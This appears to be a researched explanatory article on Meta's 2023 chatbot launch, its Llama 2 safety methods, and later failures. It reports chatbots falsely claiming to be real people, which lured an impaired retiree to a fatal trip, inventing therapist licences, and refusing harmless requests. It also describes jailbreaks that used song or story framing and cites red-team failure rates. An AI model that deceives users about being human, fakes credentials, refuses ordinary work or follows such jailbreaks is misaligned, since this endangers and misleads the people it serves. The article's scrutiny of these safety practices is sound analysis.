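# Meta's "Building Generative AI Features Responsibly" (September 2023) and how its safety claims held up

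## What did Meta launch and publish in September 2023?

On 27 September 2023, Meta launched a chatbot assistant and 28 other chatbots with their own personalities. The same day, it posted a short article on its newsroom site, *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (the September post), explaining what it had done to make them safe. An 18-page document with a nearly identical title, *Building Generative AI Responsibly* (the September report), gives the details. Reporters, outside testers and litigants have since produced evidence that bears on Meta's safety claims, though much of it concerns later models or characters that users made.

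### The launch

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the products at Connect, the company's developers' conference. Meta AI was the general-purpose one. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices*, people could message it in WhatsApp, Messenger or Instagram to get current information through Microsoft's Bing search engine or a photorealistic picture from a typed description. Friends in a group chat could also ask it to suggest a hiking trail.

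The 28 AI characters, by contrast, were "about entertainment", Zuckerberg told the audience before playing a round of a role-playing game with one of them on stage (Oreskovic, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just launched Meta's plan to catch up on AI*). That character, Dungeon Master, had the face of the rapper Snoop Dogg. The former quarterback Tom Brady appeared as Bru, a wisecracking sports debater, and the model Kendall Jenner as Billie, whom Meta billed as a "ride-or-die companion". The announcement lists fourteen such performers, with three more to come. Users typed messages, and the character answered in text while its face on the screen laughed or rolled its eyes.

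The celebrities lent their faces but not their names or opinions. Meta compared them to actors in a film, according to *Parents and therapists worried about teen social media addiction say Meta’s lifelike* (Sternlicht, 2023). The article also cites a report in The Information that one star would get $5 million over two years for about six hours in a studio. Meta relied on labels to make clear that Billie, the character with Jenner's face, was neither Jenner nor a person.

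Meta also announced three image tools. AI stickers turn a typed description into a small picture for a chat, restyle redraws a photo in a chosen style, and backdrop replaces a photo's background. The chatbots opened in beta, an unfinished test version, and only in the United States. Stickers went to selected English-language users over the following month, while restyle and backdrop were still "coming soon". The minimum age for all the generative AI features was 13.

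Meta also announced that it would open AI Studio, the tool it had used to make the characters, to people outside the company. It opened the tool to the wider public in July 2024, so the only characters available when Meta wrote its September 2023 claims were those it had made.

### The technology underneath

All the chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Meta's *AI systems that generate text* (2023), an explainer for ordinary users, describes how this produces a reply. The model predicts a first word from the user's prompt, then a second from the prompt plus that word, and continues until the reply is complete. The same prompt can produce different replies, and the model cannot check whether a reply is true. So nobody can review and approve a chatbot's answers in advance, and a developer can only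 sample them and estimate how often they go wrong.

Meta released the language model Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to use in research or, under a licence, in business. According to the paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its largest version has 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. After this training, a model only continues text. Developers then use fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of selected examples, to make it hold a conversation or turn down a request. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned a version for dialogue, Llama 2-Chat, and published extensive safety tests of it.

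Meta wrote that it had built the "custom" models behind the launch chatbots on Llama 2. In a separate privacy post that day, Meta explained that these were new models whose training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts, whereas Llama 2 was not trained on any Meta user data. Test results for Llama 2-Chat are therefore evidence about a closely related model rather than the product itself. Touvron and colleagues had warned that their testing was in English and could not cover every situation, so developers should run their own safety tests on any application before deploying it.

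### The documents and their five steps

Along with the announcement, Meta published the September post, the September report, the privacy post and two "system cards" on launch day. System cards are Meta's plain-language explanations of how one of its AI systems works and where it fails. The two cards are the explainer on text and Meta's *AI systems that generate images* (2023). Both appear on Meta's public list, *System cards*, and both give 27 September 2023, launch day, as the date of their last update.

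The September post is the one most people would have read. Meta makes six points about safety in it: experts attack the models to find weaknesses, fine-tuning makes helpful answers more likely, the models learn safety guidelines, Meta has begun work on bias, filters catch harmful replies before users see them, and users can report harmful replies the filters miss. Under the heading about stopping people from spreading misinformation with generative AI, Meta mostly describes the systems it uses to moderate posts, which have little to do with what a chatbot might tell someone.

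The September report takes its structure from Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), released with Llama 2 as advice for outside companies that wanted to build products on the model. The guide has a chapter on the underlying model, followed by four numbered stages of product development. In the September report, Meta counts the chapter and the four stages as five steps and goes through them for its own products.

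| Step | Meta's advice to developers, July 2023 | Meta's account of its own features, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model | Meta had done this part for them, with Llama 2 | Used licensed data, public web pages and public Facebook and Instagram posts; left out sites such as LinkedIn that often carry personal details |
| Choose the use | Work out how the product could affect users and others | Chose conversation, entertainment and image-making; considered five kinds of risk, from privacy to misuse |
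| Fine-tune for safety | Write a content policy, train to it, measure the result against safety benchmarks | Trained the models on human judgments of safe answers, then set testers to attack them |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Screen prompts and replies, in every language of the region | Screened both, and substituted a pre-written reply when a filter found a problem |
| Be transparent | Tell people that they are talking to a machine, and let them report bad replies | Added notices, visible marks on realistic images, system cards and feedback buttons |

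Meta described itself here as "acting in the role of a developer". This was a change from July, when it had supplied the model and told others that they were responsible for the safety of the finished product. In September the product was Meta's own, and its audience included thirteen-year-olds. Meta said it had followed the steps in the guide that were relevant to its uses, but it did not specify which steps it judged irrelevant.

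Meta explains why there are so many layers by comparing a generative AI product to a car. The language model is the engine, and fine-tuning adds the parts that make the car drivable. Brakes, airbags and seatbelts come next, and they differ between a truck and a race car. The comparison describes the engineering fairly, but a buyer judging a car's safety would also look for crash tests, and the September report has no equivalent for the products Meta launched.

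### What the documents leave out

The September report describes methods. Meta names its techniques and gives some idea of the effort (thousands of additional hours of adversarial testing), but it doesn't report how often Meta AI or any character produced harmful replies, before or after this work. It also gives no level of failure above which it would have held a product back. Outside contractors helped with some of the testing, but Meta published none of their findings, and no independent body audited the result. Under the closing heading, "Iterative evaluation and benchmarking", Meta refers readers to the Llama 2 paper for evaluations of safety and helpfulness. The only concrete finding in that section, that "he" appears more often than "she" in the training data, is also about Llama 2.

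Meta may have made these measurements even though its report included no results. In the *Responsible Use Guide*, Meta told developers to evaluate a fine-tuned model against safety benchmarks suited to its use and to repeat this until satisfied, but it did not tell them to publish the scores. Meta could have followed its own advice in full without publishing any scores, so readers in 2023 could not tell whether it had done so or had tested too little.

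Meta was more open about weaknesses in general terms. It opens the September post by admitting that the models could return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs. In the longer document, it adds that they might repeat stereotypes, work less well in languages other than English, state invented facts confidently and miss recent events. It also concedes that trying to be helpful can lead its AIs to share inappropriate information to complete a request.

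Meta had conceded that its chatbots would make errors, and users could confirm this within weeks. Sternlicht reported that Jamie Alders, a user in Massachusetts, asked the chatbot Bru for the score during the World Series and got an old, incorrect one. Bru was one of three chatbots that Meta had exempted from its warning about out-of-date knowledge. Max, a sous-chef chatbot with the face of the restaurateur Roy Choi, recommended restaurants to Alders that do not exist. This was one user's experience with two chatbots, and nobody outside Meta could say how often such errors occurred.

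### Senator Markey's letter and Meta's reply

On launch day Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Zuckerberg. Three days earlier the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta was planning dozens of chatbots, some with "sassy" personalities, to attract younger users. Markey (2023) urged Meta to pause the release of any chatbot until it understood the effect on young users. He argued that a chatbot that seems like a real person could keep teenagers on the platform longer, get more personal information from them and blur the line between conversation and advertising. He was also worried by Meta's record, because a flaw in Messenger Kids, its app for children aged 6 to 12, had once let them get around the protections against talking to strangers.

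He attached six questions. Meta (2023) answered on 25 October, a week after his deadline, in a letter from Kevin Martin, its vice president for North America policy. By then the chatbots had been out for four weeks, and Meta had not paused them. Much of the letter repeats the September post, in places word for word, but some of it is new. Martin gave the minimum age as 13 and wrote that Meta considered it "imperative" to build models on data from teenagers as well as adults. He also wrote that Meta had no specific plans to advertise inside the chatbots' answers, but left open that it might one day use conversations with them to personalise ads.

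Martin gave thin answers to two of Markey's questions. Markey asked Meta to identify any tests for discrimination against users by race, sex or other protected characteristics. Martin named none and pointed instead to Meta's general safety work and its steps against bias. Markey also asked whether Meta had researched the social and emotional impact of chatbots on younger users, and requested any such research. Martin listed safeguards and advisory councils but neither cited a study nor said that there was none. Two years later, Markey (2025) complained in another letter to Zuckerberg that Meta had ignored this question.

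In July 2023, Meta and six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the sixth commitment, companies publish a report on every significant new model within scope, including their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The September report lacks nearly all of this information. In his sixth question, Markey asked whether Meta would report on its chatbots in line with this commitment. Meta replied that the commitments were geared toward future models at the industry frontier, "as distinct from our recently released AI features developed using Llama 2".

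The text of the commitments supports Meta on the reporting duty. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, read the clause the same way in July, well before Meta was in any dispute over it, and noted that it excluded every system no stronger than GPT-4. Llama 2 was clearly weaker. Touvron and colleagues reported that its largest version scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, compared with 86.4 for GPT-4.

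The defence is weaker for the rest of Markey's question, which was about research on discrimination and bias. The seventh commitment covers that research, along with protecting children, and its wording is not limited to any particular class of model. The timing is also somewhat awkward, because Meta's launch-day privacy post had cited the White House commitments among the efforts that help it improve people's experience of "our generative AI features". A month later, Meta placed those same features outside the commitments' focus.

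Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that when eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, the government had changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. A custom successor to Llama 2 might conceivably have met that test. It is unclear whether the new wording bound Meta, which had signed in July, and Meta published no comparison of the two models.

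The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments, so nobody was responsible for settling such questions. Wang and colleagues later did some of this monitoring themselves, scoring 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Meta met 20 of 30 criteria, compared with an average of 16. The score is based on Meta's disclosures, and criteria about a specific model were applied to its flagship model, so the score does not assess the 2023 chatbots. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with two child-safety organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

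## How were the chatbots trained and tested for safety?

Meta trained the launch chatbots to prefer safe answers, paid people to try to provoke unsafe ones, and added filters to catch what the training missed. It described these steps in the September report but did not publish how many examples it used for the custom models, how it weighed safety against helpfulness, or how strict it made the filters.

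The detailed numbers come from the Llama 2 paper of July 2023 and describe Llama 2-Chat. The product models differed from it in ways that could affect safety. In *Meta is putting AI chatbots everywhere*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, told Heath that Meta had added conversation data to make Meta AI sound friendlier, tuned it to be concise and let it use more of the earlier conversation. He would not say exactly what Meta had trained it on.

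### Learning from human judgments

Safety training for Llama 2-Chat began with annotators, people hired to write and judge examples. They wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe answer, along with the answer the model should give. That answer was supposed to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and add further information if possible. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting these examples after a few thousand because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'.

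Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers instead of writing them. An annotator wrote a risky prompt, read two answers from the model, picked the safer one and recorded whether each was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so the developers trained a reward model to imitate them. This is a copy of the chat model, altered so that it produces a score instead of the next word. For each pair, training tries to reduce the quantity

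loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss rises to 2.13. Over more than a million comparisons, about helpfulness as well as safety, this pushes the scores towards the order people chose.

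Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. Accurate instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked but unsafe, so a single model would have to score the same answer both high and low. It would also have to learn both which answer is better and whether the question is an attack or innocent. Touvron and colleagues suspected that these conflicting demands would make a single reward model less accurate.

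Their accuracy figures fit that explanation, though more clearly for helpfulness than for safety. On pairs that annotators had judged for helpfulness, the helpfulness model matched their choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On pairs judged for safety, the gap was small, with the safety model at 64.5% and the helpfulness model at 62.8%. Close calls lower these averages. Where annotators had marked the safer answer as significantly better, the safety model matched their choice in 94.3% of cases. Meta reported that two reward models had worked better than one for the product models, but gave no figures.

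### Which score counts

In the last stage of training, Llama 2-Chat wrote answers, and the safety and helpfulness reward models each scored them. Training used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly, and nobody has tagged the prompt as risky. (The scores here are invented.) An answer that recommends gradual changes scores 0.90 for safety and 0.70 for helpfulness, so the rule uses 0.70. An answer that details a starvation diet scores 0.10 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness. Its safety score is below the threshold, so the rule uses 0.10, and training favours the gradual changes. But if the safety model had given the starvation diet 0.20, above the threshold, the rule would have used its helpfulness score of 0.95,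 and training would have favoured the dangerous answer.

That second case is a real possibility. On the paper's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, so the threshold seldom flagged a safe answer. But it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Tagging helps with the rest when someone has recognised the prompt as risky, but not when a conversation looks harmless at the start.

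The developers also subtracted a penalty from the model's reward when its answers differed too much from those of the original model. Without this penalty, a model can learn to write answers that the reward model scores highly but people would rate badly.

### Training on the model's own careful answers

Meta also used a technique called context distillation for Llama 2-Chat and the products. The developers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, which makes the model answer more carefully. They then fine-tune the model on the prompt and the careful answer, without the instruction, so that it learns to respond as though the instruction were still there.

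Touvron and colleagues found that when the original answer was already good, the instruction could make it vaguer and fill it with generic concerns, so they kept the new version only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. With all the safety data included, Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts in the helpfulness tests. It refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. When Heath tried Meta AI shortly before launch, it declined to help make a dirty bomb, but also to advise on how to break up with someone. One such refusal in a short demo doesn't establish a rate, but it is a hint that Meta had made the product more cautious than Llama 2-Chat, through training or filters.

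To test safety directly, Touvron and colleagues gave the finished models roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts and had three people judge each answer. About 4% of the 34-billion-parameter version's answers violated the safety guidelines. Across the models they compared, including other developers', unsafe answers were more common in multi-turn conversations than after a single prompt. That matters for the AI characters, which Meta built for long, chatty exchanges.

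### Red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find and fix its weaknesses. More than 350 people did this for Llama 2-Chat, including creative writers and specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They found that early versions that refused a direct request would often comply when asked for the same content as a song or a story. Phrasing the request in positive, empowering language also worked reliably. The developers used the results to train the model further, then had the testers try again.

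Touvron and colleagues measured progress by how many prompts per tester per hour drew a violating answer. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

This measure depends on the testers as well as the model, so it would also fall if the testers were running out of ideas. The paper also reports that, on average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, which partly addresses this problem. But the developers had been training on data from those exercises, so the figure shows that they fixed known weaknesses but not how many unknown ones remained.

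For the products, Meta built on this work with specialised teams and separate tests for leaks of private information. Meta said that testers covered risks including planning crimes, human trafficking, drugs and other restricted substances, sexually explicit material, unqualified health or financial advice, and privacy breaches.

The list doesn't mention emotional dependence on a chatbot or chatbots claiming to be human, but the word "including" means Meta may have tested for both. A topic's absence doesn't prove that Meta didn't test for it, since the list also leaves out self-harm, which Meta had clearly worked on. The September post said the chatbots would suggest local suicide-prevention and eating-disorder organisations where appropriate.

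The list matches the one in the Llama 2 paper almost word for word, but that paper covered a general-purpose model. Meta was now releasing characters with a face, a personality and, in one case, a promise of companionship, and the list included no risks specific to them. The Llama 2 paper had even counted role-playing, which an AI character does all the time, among the ways to manipulate a model into an unsafe answer.

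### Where the "thousands of hours" come from

Meta's most quoted claim about testing, from its September post, is that experts had spent "thousands of hours" stress-testing the models. In the longer report, Meta described "thousands of additional hours" on top of the earlier work on Llama 2. For Heath's launch article, Al-Dahle gave a more precise figure of 6,000 hours and said employees were holding thousands of conversations with the model every day. All these figures come from Meta.

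Six thousand hours is roughly what three people work in a year, which is a serious effort but not an enormous one for a product that Meta was putting into apps with billions of users. The hours alone don't show how many violating answers the testers found, or how many of the problems Meta then fixed. If they succeeded as often as the testers of the small Llama 2-Chat model, they would have found about 2,700 violating answers at that model's final rate of 0.45 an hour, or 10,800 at its earlier rate of 1.8.

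Llama 2, the technology underlying the chatbots, went through one large public test a month before they came out. Meta (2023) told the organisers of the UK AI Safety Summit that it had submitted the model to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas that August, where more than 2,500 people attacked it and models from other companies.

### Filters around the model

Because training only makes unsafe answers less likely, Meta added classifiers, automated filters that check whether a prompt or an answer breaks the rules. Some apply fixed rules and others are trained models. Meta also used the data from red teaming to fine-tune large language models (LLMs) for this job alone, calling them "safety LLMs". When a filter detects a likely violation, the user gets a pre-written safety message instead of the chatbot's answer.

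This kind of filter can catch an answer that the chatbot's training failed to prevent. But the two layers aren't independent, because the same red-team exercises supplied examples for both. If the testers never tried to draw a character into a manipulative friendship, for example, neither the chatbot nor the safety LLM would have learned from examples of it. Meta wrote that it was continuously measuring how well the classifiers worked, but it published none of the measurements.

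Meta used a different method to counter stereotypes in pictures. The system can add words to a request before it reaches the image model. A request for a nurse might become a request for a male nurse one time and a female nurse the next. This works for stereotypes that someone has anticipated.

### The first weeks

Users found failures almost immediately, most visibly in the AI stickers. In early October 2023 the Montreal artist Pier-Olivier Desbiens posted stickers that the tool had made from typed descriptions. Vice's *Meta’s Deranged AI-Generated Stickers Include Waluigi with a Gun* describes stickers of child soldiers, the Nintendo character Waluigi with a rifle, and a nude Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. The Verge's *Facebook’s new AI-generated stickers are lewd, rude, and occasionally nude* (2023) covers the same user's experiments. The stickers came from Emu, Meta's image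 model, so they aren't evidence about the chatbots' training. They are still relevant to the filters, because Meta had said that it also screened prompts and outputs for its image models.

Desbiens had been trying to get strange results, but a case the following month is harder to attribute to deliberate provocation. Bhuiyan (2023), in *WhatsApp’s AI shows gun-wielding children when prompted with ‘Palestine’*, reported that WhatsApp's sticker tool produced a gun, or a boy with a gun, for the prompts "Palestinian", "Palestine" and "Muslim boy Palestinian". For "Israeli boy" it drew children playing football and reading. Results varied between users, but the Guardian reproduced them in its own tests. None of these prompts breaks a rule, so a prompt filter would have had no reason to block them. Meta had said it was working to counteract this sort of stereotype.

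Sternlicht (2023), in *Meta's AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D'Amelio and Tom Brady*, tested several of the celebrity characters before they were open to the general public. Coco, who had the face of the TikTok star Charli D'Amelio, said she didn't really do Dunkin because coffee made her jittery, although D'Amelio had a multi-year partnership with the coffee chain. Bru, Brady's character, seemed to have no information about TB12, Brady's own line of snacks. The tests show that Meta had little control over what a character would say about a subject its makers had not prepared for, although these answers put nobody in danger and Meta had never promised that characters would respect endorsement deals.

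In mid-October, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, cited the thousands of hours of red teaming in Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg Working to Prevent 'Inappropriate' Replies from New AI Chatbots* (2023) but conceded, "We can't guarantee that they won't spew something inappropriate". He added that Meta could keep retraining the model. That describes the method accurately, since it makes bad answers less likely but can't rule them out. It also meant that Meta would find some of the remaining problems only after the public had encountered them.

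### The red-team report of June 2025

Failure rates from one of Meta's internal tests became public more than two years later, through New Mexico's lawsuit against the company over the safety of young users. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified as an expert witness and cited the test in court. According to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), it concerned a product that Meta had not released. The internal report, dated 6 June 2025, gives these results:

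| Subject of the test conversations | Share in which the chatbot failed |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Red teamers choose their prompts to provoke failure, so a rate of 66.8% means that about two in three attempts to draw out a forbidden answer on that subject succeeded. It does not mean that two in three conversations with teenagers, or even two in three ordinary conversations that touched on the subject, would have gone wrong. NYU's own notice, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, states that Meta's chatbots violated content policies "up to 67% of the time" without mentioning how the prompts were chosen or that the product was never released.

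Even so, the figures are bad. Hostile prompts don't necessarily produce a failure rate of two thirds, since Llama 2-Chat had failed on about 4% of the adversarial prompts in its 2023 evaluation. The two tests used different prompts, rules and models, so we can't use the gap to measure a decline. But a model that fails on most hostile prompts about child sexual exploitation has weak safety training in the area where a company has the least excuse for it. These results came nearly two years after Meta had described its methods as established practice.

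Meta says that test is why it never launched the product. If so, the process worked as Meta had promised in 2023, because testers attacked the system before release and found serious weaknesses, and the company acted on the result. If a red team reports only low failure rates, it may just have asked easy questions. The release process could therefore have worked even though the model did badly in the test.

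It matters more whether Meta was as careful with the chatbots it did release, and McCoy, a witness for the state, thought it was not. On 16 February 2026, he told the court that internal documents showed Meta had released its chatbot features, and its short-video feature Reels, without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). One cancelled product is weak evidence against his claim. Failure rates from the same test, run on the chatbots that teenagers could use, would be much better evidence.

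## Did the labels make clear that people were talking to a machine?

Training and filters affect what a chatbot writes, but they don't catch everything. Readers who know from a label that a machine wrote a message can discount it or leave the chat, even when the message is false.

### What Meta promised

In the September report, Meta promised to tell people clearly when they were dealing with an AI, so they could choose not to engage. In the September post, it added that the product would warn users about inaccurate or inappropriate answers. Kevin Martin went a little further in his October 2023 reply to Senator Markey, writing that Meta made chats with AI "visually distinct" so nobody would confuse them with personal messages, and that it had written its notices at reading levels suited to young people.

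Meta promised visible marks on images that people created or edited with Meta AI, restyle or backdrop. Images from the Meta AI assistant carried a watermark built into the image. Meta planned no such marks for stickers, reasoning that they don't look like photographs and so are unlikely to mislead anyone. It was also developing ways to record an image's origin inside the file, some of which worked in Meta AI's image generator at launch.

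The system cards, meant for people who wanted to know more, included a demonstration in which readers could change a prompt and see how the answer changed. In the card on text, Meta reminded readers that AIs aren't human, however lifelike their answers. It also listed "claiming to be a real person" among the false statements a language model might produce. Meta therefore knew about this failure on launch day, but it put the warning on a separate website, where someone in the middle of a conversation was unlikely to see it.

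### The end of the celebrity characters

Meta dropped the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, less than a year after launching them. Futurism called this a "major — though unsurprising — U-turn". Some of the other characters from 2023 stayed online. In January 2025, 404 Media found that they still answered messages, though their profiles had no new posts since April 2024.

After a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms in much the same way as accounts do, users went looking for them. They found Liv, a character Meta had created as a "proud Black queer momma of two." When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah questioned Liv, the chatbot replied that its creators included no Black people. Fortune (2025) reported that it had told a white friend of Attiah's that it was Italian American. Another character, Grandpa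 Brian, described itself to a CNN journalist as a retired African American entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938.

Liv's account of its creators isn't reliable evidence, because a language model can make up such details. Attiah knew that she was talking to a machine, so the label had worked in her case. But Meta failed to deliver the part of its promise that gave people the choice not to engage. According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), Instagram users reported that they couldn't block, restrict or report the characters. Meta blamed a bug that prevented blocking, and removed the remaining accounts to fix it.

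### Thongbue Wongbandue

Meta had kept one of the celebrity characters in a different form. Billie, the older-sister character with Kendall Jenner's face, became "Big sis Billie", shown with a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman. It opened conversations on Messenger with the same words as the original, introducing itself as the user's older sister and confidante.

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes what happened when Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, came across the chatbot. Wongbandue had never fully recovered his concentration after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

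Wongbandue's first message to the chatbot, Big sis Billie, was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. According to his daughter Julie, every message after that was flirtatious. He at first addressed the chatbot as his sister and invited it to visit. He also told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. He never asked for romantic role play. When the chatbot declared feelings "beyond just sisterly love", he suggested waiting until they had met.

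The chatbot then proposed a meeting. Wongbandue asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a New York street address, an apartment number and a door code.

His family spent 25 March trying to keep him at home. His wife hid his phone and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He set off that evening with a suitcase to catch a train, and fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support. His family learned who he had been going to meet only when they opened Messenger the day after the fall, and Julie had to explain to her mother that the woman at the top of the inbox was an AI.

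Meta put a notice at the top of the chat that read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the character's name, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside its picture. The check mark was accurate because Meta had made the character, but a confused man could easily have taken it as proof that a real woman was writing to him.

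The chat also appeared in his ordinary inbox, directly above his conversations with family and friends. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that placing chatbots among direct messages makes them seem more human, because people have learned to treat their inbox as personal. Meta may have changed the design since 2023, when Martin described AI chats as visually distinct, but by March 2025 the difference was too slight to protect this user.

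Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. Its only comment on the character was that Big sis Billie was not Jenner and did not "purport to be" her. That was true, but Wongbandue had mistaken the chatbot for a real person, not for Jenner in particular.

Four months after the man died, a Reuters reporter tried Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. They still proposed themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly refused. They often suggested meeting in person, unprompted, and assured the reporter that they were real. Big sis Billie suggested a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan.

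Horwitz had the whole transcript, about a thousand words long, so there is little doubt about what the chatbot wrote. It's harder to know what a better label would have changed for a man in Wongbandue's condition. His daughter thought an honest answer would probably have deterred him from believing that someone was waiting in New York. He kept asking whether Billie was real, which suggests he had doubts and lends her view some support.

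### A label cannot control the reply

The notice and the letters "AI" were written in advance and were the same for every user. The chatbot generated its replies during the conversation, and they could contradict anything else on the screen. A reply has some advantages over a label it contradicts, because it is larger and more recent and answers the question the user has just asked.

A chatbot playing a character is also especially likely to claim to be real. A language model continues a conversation in a plausible way, and Meta had set this one up to play someone's older sister. In a flirtation between two people, the plausible answer to "are you real?" is yes. In the system card, Meta had treated such claims as a kind of "hallucination", the term for a model's inventions, but this one fitted the role Meta had given the model.

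The problem also arose with Meta AI under its own name, not only with characters. In April 2024 a parent asked a private Facebook group in New York about school programmes for gifted children with disabilities. 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* describes the top-ranked comment, in which Meta AI claimed to have such a child and praised a particular school. It later apologised and wrote that it had no children. The name above the comment made it fairly obvious that a machine had written it, so the parents had less reason than Wongbandue to think they were talking to a person. But the comment still presented an invented experience as advice about a real school.

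In the September report, Meta promised a notice but did not say how the chatbot should answer when a user asks if it is human. Horwitz found that the company's internal Content Risk Standards also put no restrictions on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet.

A reasonable objection to a blanket ban is that an adult who has chosen to play out a story may want the character to stay in it, and repeated reminders that it is software would spoil the fiction. But Wongbandue had not asked for a story, and he had told the chatbot he was confused. A narrower rule could have required an honest answer whenever a user seemed to be asking sincerely. The model would sometimes misjudge this, but an unneeded reminder that it is a machine would do an adult user very little harm.

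Lawmakers have mostly focused on the notice. By August 2025 several states, including New York and Maine, had passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines. New York's rule requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least once every three hours. The repeated notice would help in a long conversation, where the first one has scrolled out of view. But someone can exchange a thousand words with a chatbot in much less than three hours, and the chatbot can still claim to be human right after a reminder.

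### Invented licences

AI Studio let users create thousands of characters, including ones that posed as therapists. For *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* (404 Media, April 2025), a reporter spent weeks talking to such chatbots, some made by other users and some by the reporter. One claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years' experience. It gave an invented licence number and offered to guide the reporter through checking it with the licensing authorities. Most of the therapy chatbots tested produced similar credentials when pressed.

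Users who know they are talking to software can still believe that a qualified professional designed it or vouches for it, although a notice that a machine is writing should make clear that the writer has no human therapist's licence. Users also can't tell which messages are inaccurate from a warning that "some" may be.

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and almost two dozen other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about Meta and its competitor Character.AI. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports that one therapy character on Meta's platform had 2 million interactions and another had 1.3 million messages. The federation also made its own character and instructed it not to claim a licence, but the chatbot still said it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a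 fake licence number when asked.

In that test, the maker had asked for honesty and the underlying system still failed to produce it, so the failure can't be explained by a user deliberately building a fraudulent therapist. The test covered only one character, however, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

Meta had recently added a scripted reply for users who mentioned a "licensed therapist", in which the chatbot was supposed to say that it had no licence. Unlike a label, the reply appeared in the conversation itself, and Meta could presumably have scripted a similar one for users who asked whether the chatbot was human. The script was crude, since characters unrelated to therapy also gave the reply when the phrase came up. That month, four Democratic senators wrote to Meta that their staff had independently replicated many of the reporters' results, and urged the company to limit the "blatant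 deception".

Meta's terms of service already barred users from seeking professional advice from its AIs. According to the complaint, Meta allowed and promoted characters that plainly invited people to break this rule. The criticism is fair, because a term that forbids seeking medical advice does little for users when the app has just introduced them to a character presented as a therapist.

### "Parody" as a label

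Meta also relied on labels to distinguish acceptable imitations of celebrities from forbidden ones. In 2023 the stars had agreed to lend their faces to characters with other names. Two years later, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots that used the names and likenesses of stars who had not agreed. Users had made many of them, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Swift. Users interacted more than 10 million times with that employee's chatbots, some of which were unconnected to celebrities. Meta said the employee's chatbots were for product testing.

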